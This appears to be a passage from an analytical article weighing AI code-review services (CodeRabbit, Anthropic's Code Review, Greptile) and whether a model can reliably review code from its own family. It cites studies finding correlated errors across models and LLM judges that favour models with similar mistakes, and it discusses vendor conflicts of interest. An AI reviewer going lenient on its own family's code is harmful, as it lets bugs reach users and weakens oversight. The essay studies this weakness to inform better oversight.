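There is some evidence for the deeper kind of blind spot. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, so a reviewer from another laboratory should catch some extra bugs. But the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies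 had built them. The overlap among the four reviewers that Zhang and colleagues tested is consistent with this.

A reviewer might also notice a weakness but underestimate how serious it is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. An AI reviewer with the same tendency would be most lenient towards code from its own model family.

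These experiments used test questions and written answers rather than pull requests. A reviewer that can search a project and run its tests can find mistakes in ways that a model answering a question can't. A direct test would have Claude and an OpenAI model each write a set of programs, then have both models review both sets. If Claude found 50% of the bugs in its own code and 60% of those in the OpenAI model's code, the OpenAI model's bugs might be easier to find. But if the OpenAI model also found a larger share of Claude's bugs than of its own, that would be good evidence that each model is worse at finding its own mistakes.

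CodeRabbit is well placed to run this test because it already compares models from both laboratories on known bugs. Thorelli and Al-Hossami compared two OpenAI models with one from Anthropic and separated out bugs that involved several files, but they did not group the bugs by which model had written them.

Even strong evidence of such blind spots wouldn't by itself be a reason to choose CodeRabbit. Its reviewer runs mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it may well use Claude to review code written with Claude Code. CodeRabbit could avoid this by sending Claude's code to an OpenAI model and vice versa, but the routing model that Lau and Flores describe chooses based on how complex a change is, not which model wrote it. A team worried about shared blind spots could use Codex to review Claude's code and be certain that a different model had reviewed it.

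### One reviewer for several coding agents

Many companies probably use more than one coding agent, and few managers want to change their review rules each time a developer switches agents. A team may also have spent months teaching CodeRabbit which advice to leave out, and that work would remain useful when the developers changed agents.

But a reviewer doesn't have to come from an independent company to do this. Code Review examines whatever is in the pull request, including code written with Codex. Anthropic also stores a team's instructions in a text file in the repository, which people can read and copy to another tool. CodeRabbit keeps its learnings in its own database, so a team may find them harder to move than Anthropic's file.

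CodeRabbit has a stronger case with companies whose code Anthropic's service can't review. At launch, Code Review worked only with GitHub. According to its documentation, it is also unavailable to organisations that have arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data, and to those using its settings for HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. A hospital group that keeps its code on GitLab, for instance, could run CodeRabbit on its own machines. Developers can use Anthropic's local review command on GitLab projects, but somebody has to run it or schedule it.

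### Should a company grade its own agent?

People usually defend this idea with a partial analogy to accounting, where the firm that prepares a company's books shouldn't also audit them. An auditor protects outsiders, such as shareholders, from a company that might want to hide bad news, but a team that buys both Claude Code and Code Review is checking code for its own benefit and can cancel either product if bugs keep reaching its users.

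Anthropic has a conflict of interest, which could favor reporting either fewer bugs or more. A reviewer that found serious bugs in every change would make Claude Code look unreliable. But Anthropic also charges by use, so more findings can lead to more fixes and reviews that it bills for. The pull request that went through more than fifty rounds shows how long this cycle can run, although Anthropic was using its own computers in that case.

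CodeRabbit has the opposite problem because it charges most customers a fixed price, so it keeps more of the money when it uses a cheaper model or reviews code less thoroughly. A customer can't easily tell whether a clean report means the code is good or the router classed the change as easy. CodeRabbit would lose customers if its reviews became noticeably worse, but people rarely notice missed bugs until much later.

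CodeRabbit's agents now write code, so it too sometimes reviews its own code. Greptile's co-founder Daksh Gupta wrote in *There Is an AI Code Review Bubble* (2026) that his company had turned down repeated requests to add features that write code. The argument against reviewing one's own code, if decisive, therefore favours Greptile over CodeRabbit.

CodeRabbit still has less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to protect any one coding agent's reputation. It can report that Claude's code is bad without hurting its main product, and it can switch to whichever company's model finds the most bugs. It also applies a team's preferences across different coding agents. But the models it uses to review code are often the same ones that wrote it, so these advantages come from its business and its knowledge of each customer's code.

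They matter most when no person reads the change. If an AI reviewer only comments, a colleague may still notice a bug it missed, but if it can approve changes, that bug may reach the product. A team that relies on automatic approval therefore has a good reason to require a second review by another lab's model. CodeRabbit would have a stronger case for supplying that review if it told customers which model had reviewed each change and guaranteed that a different one had written it.
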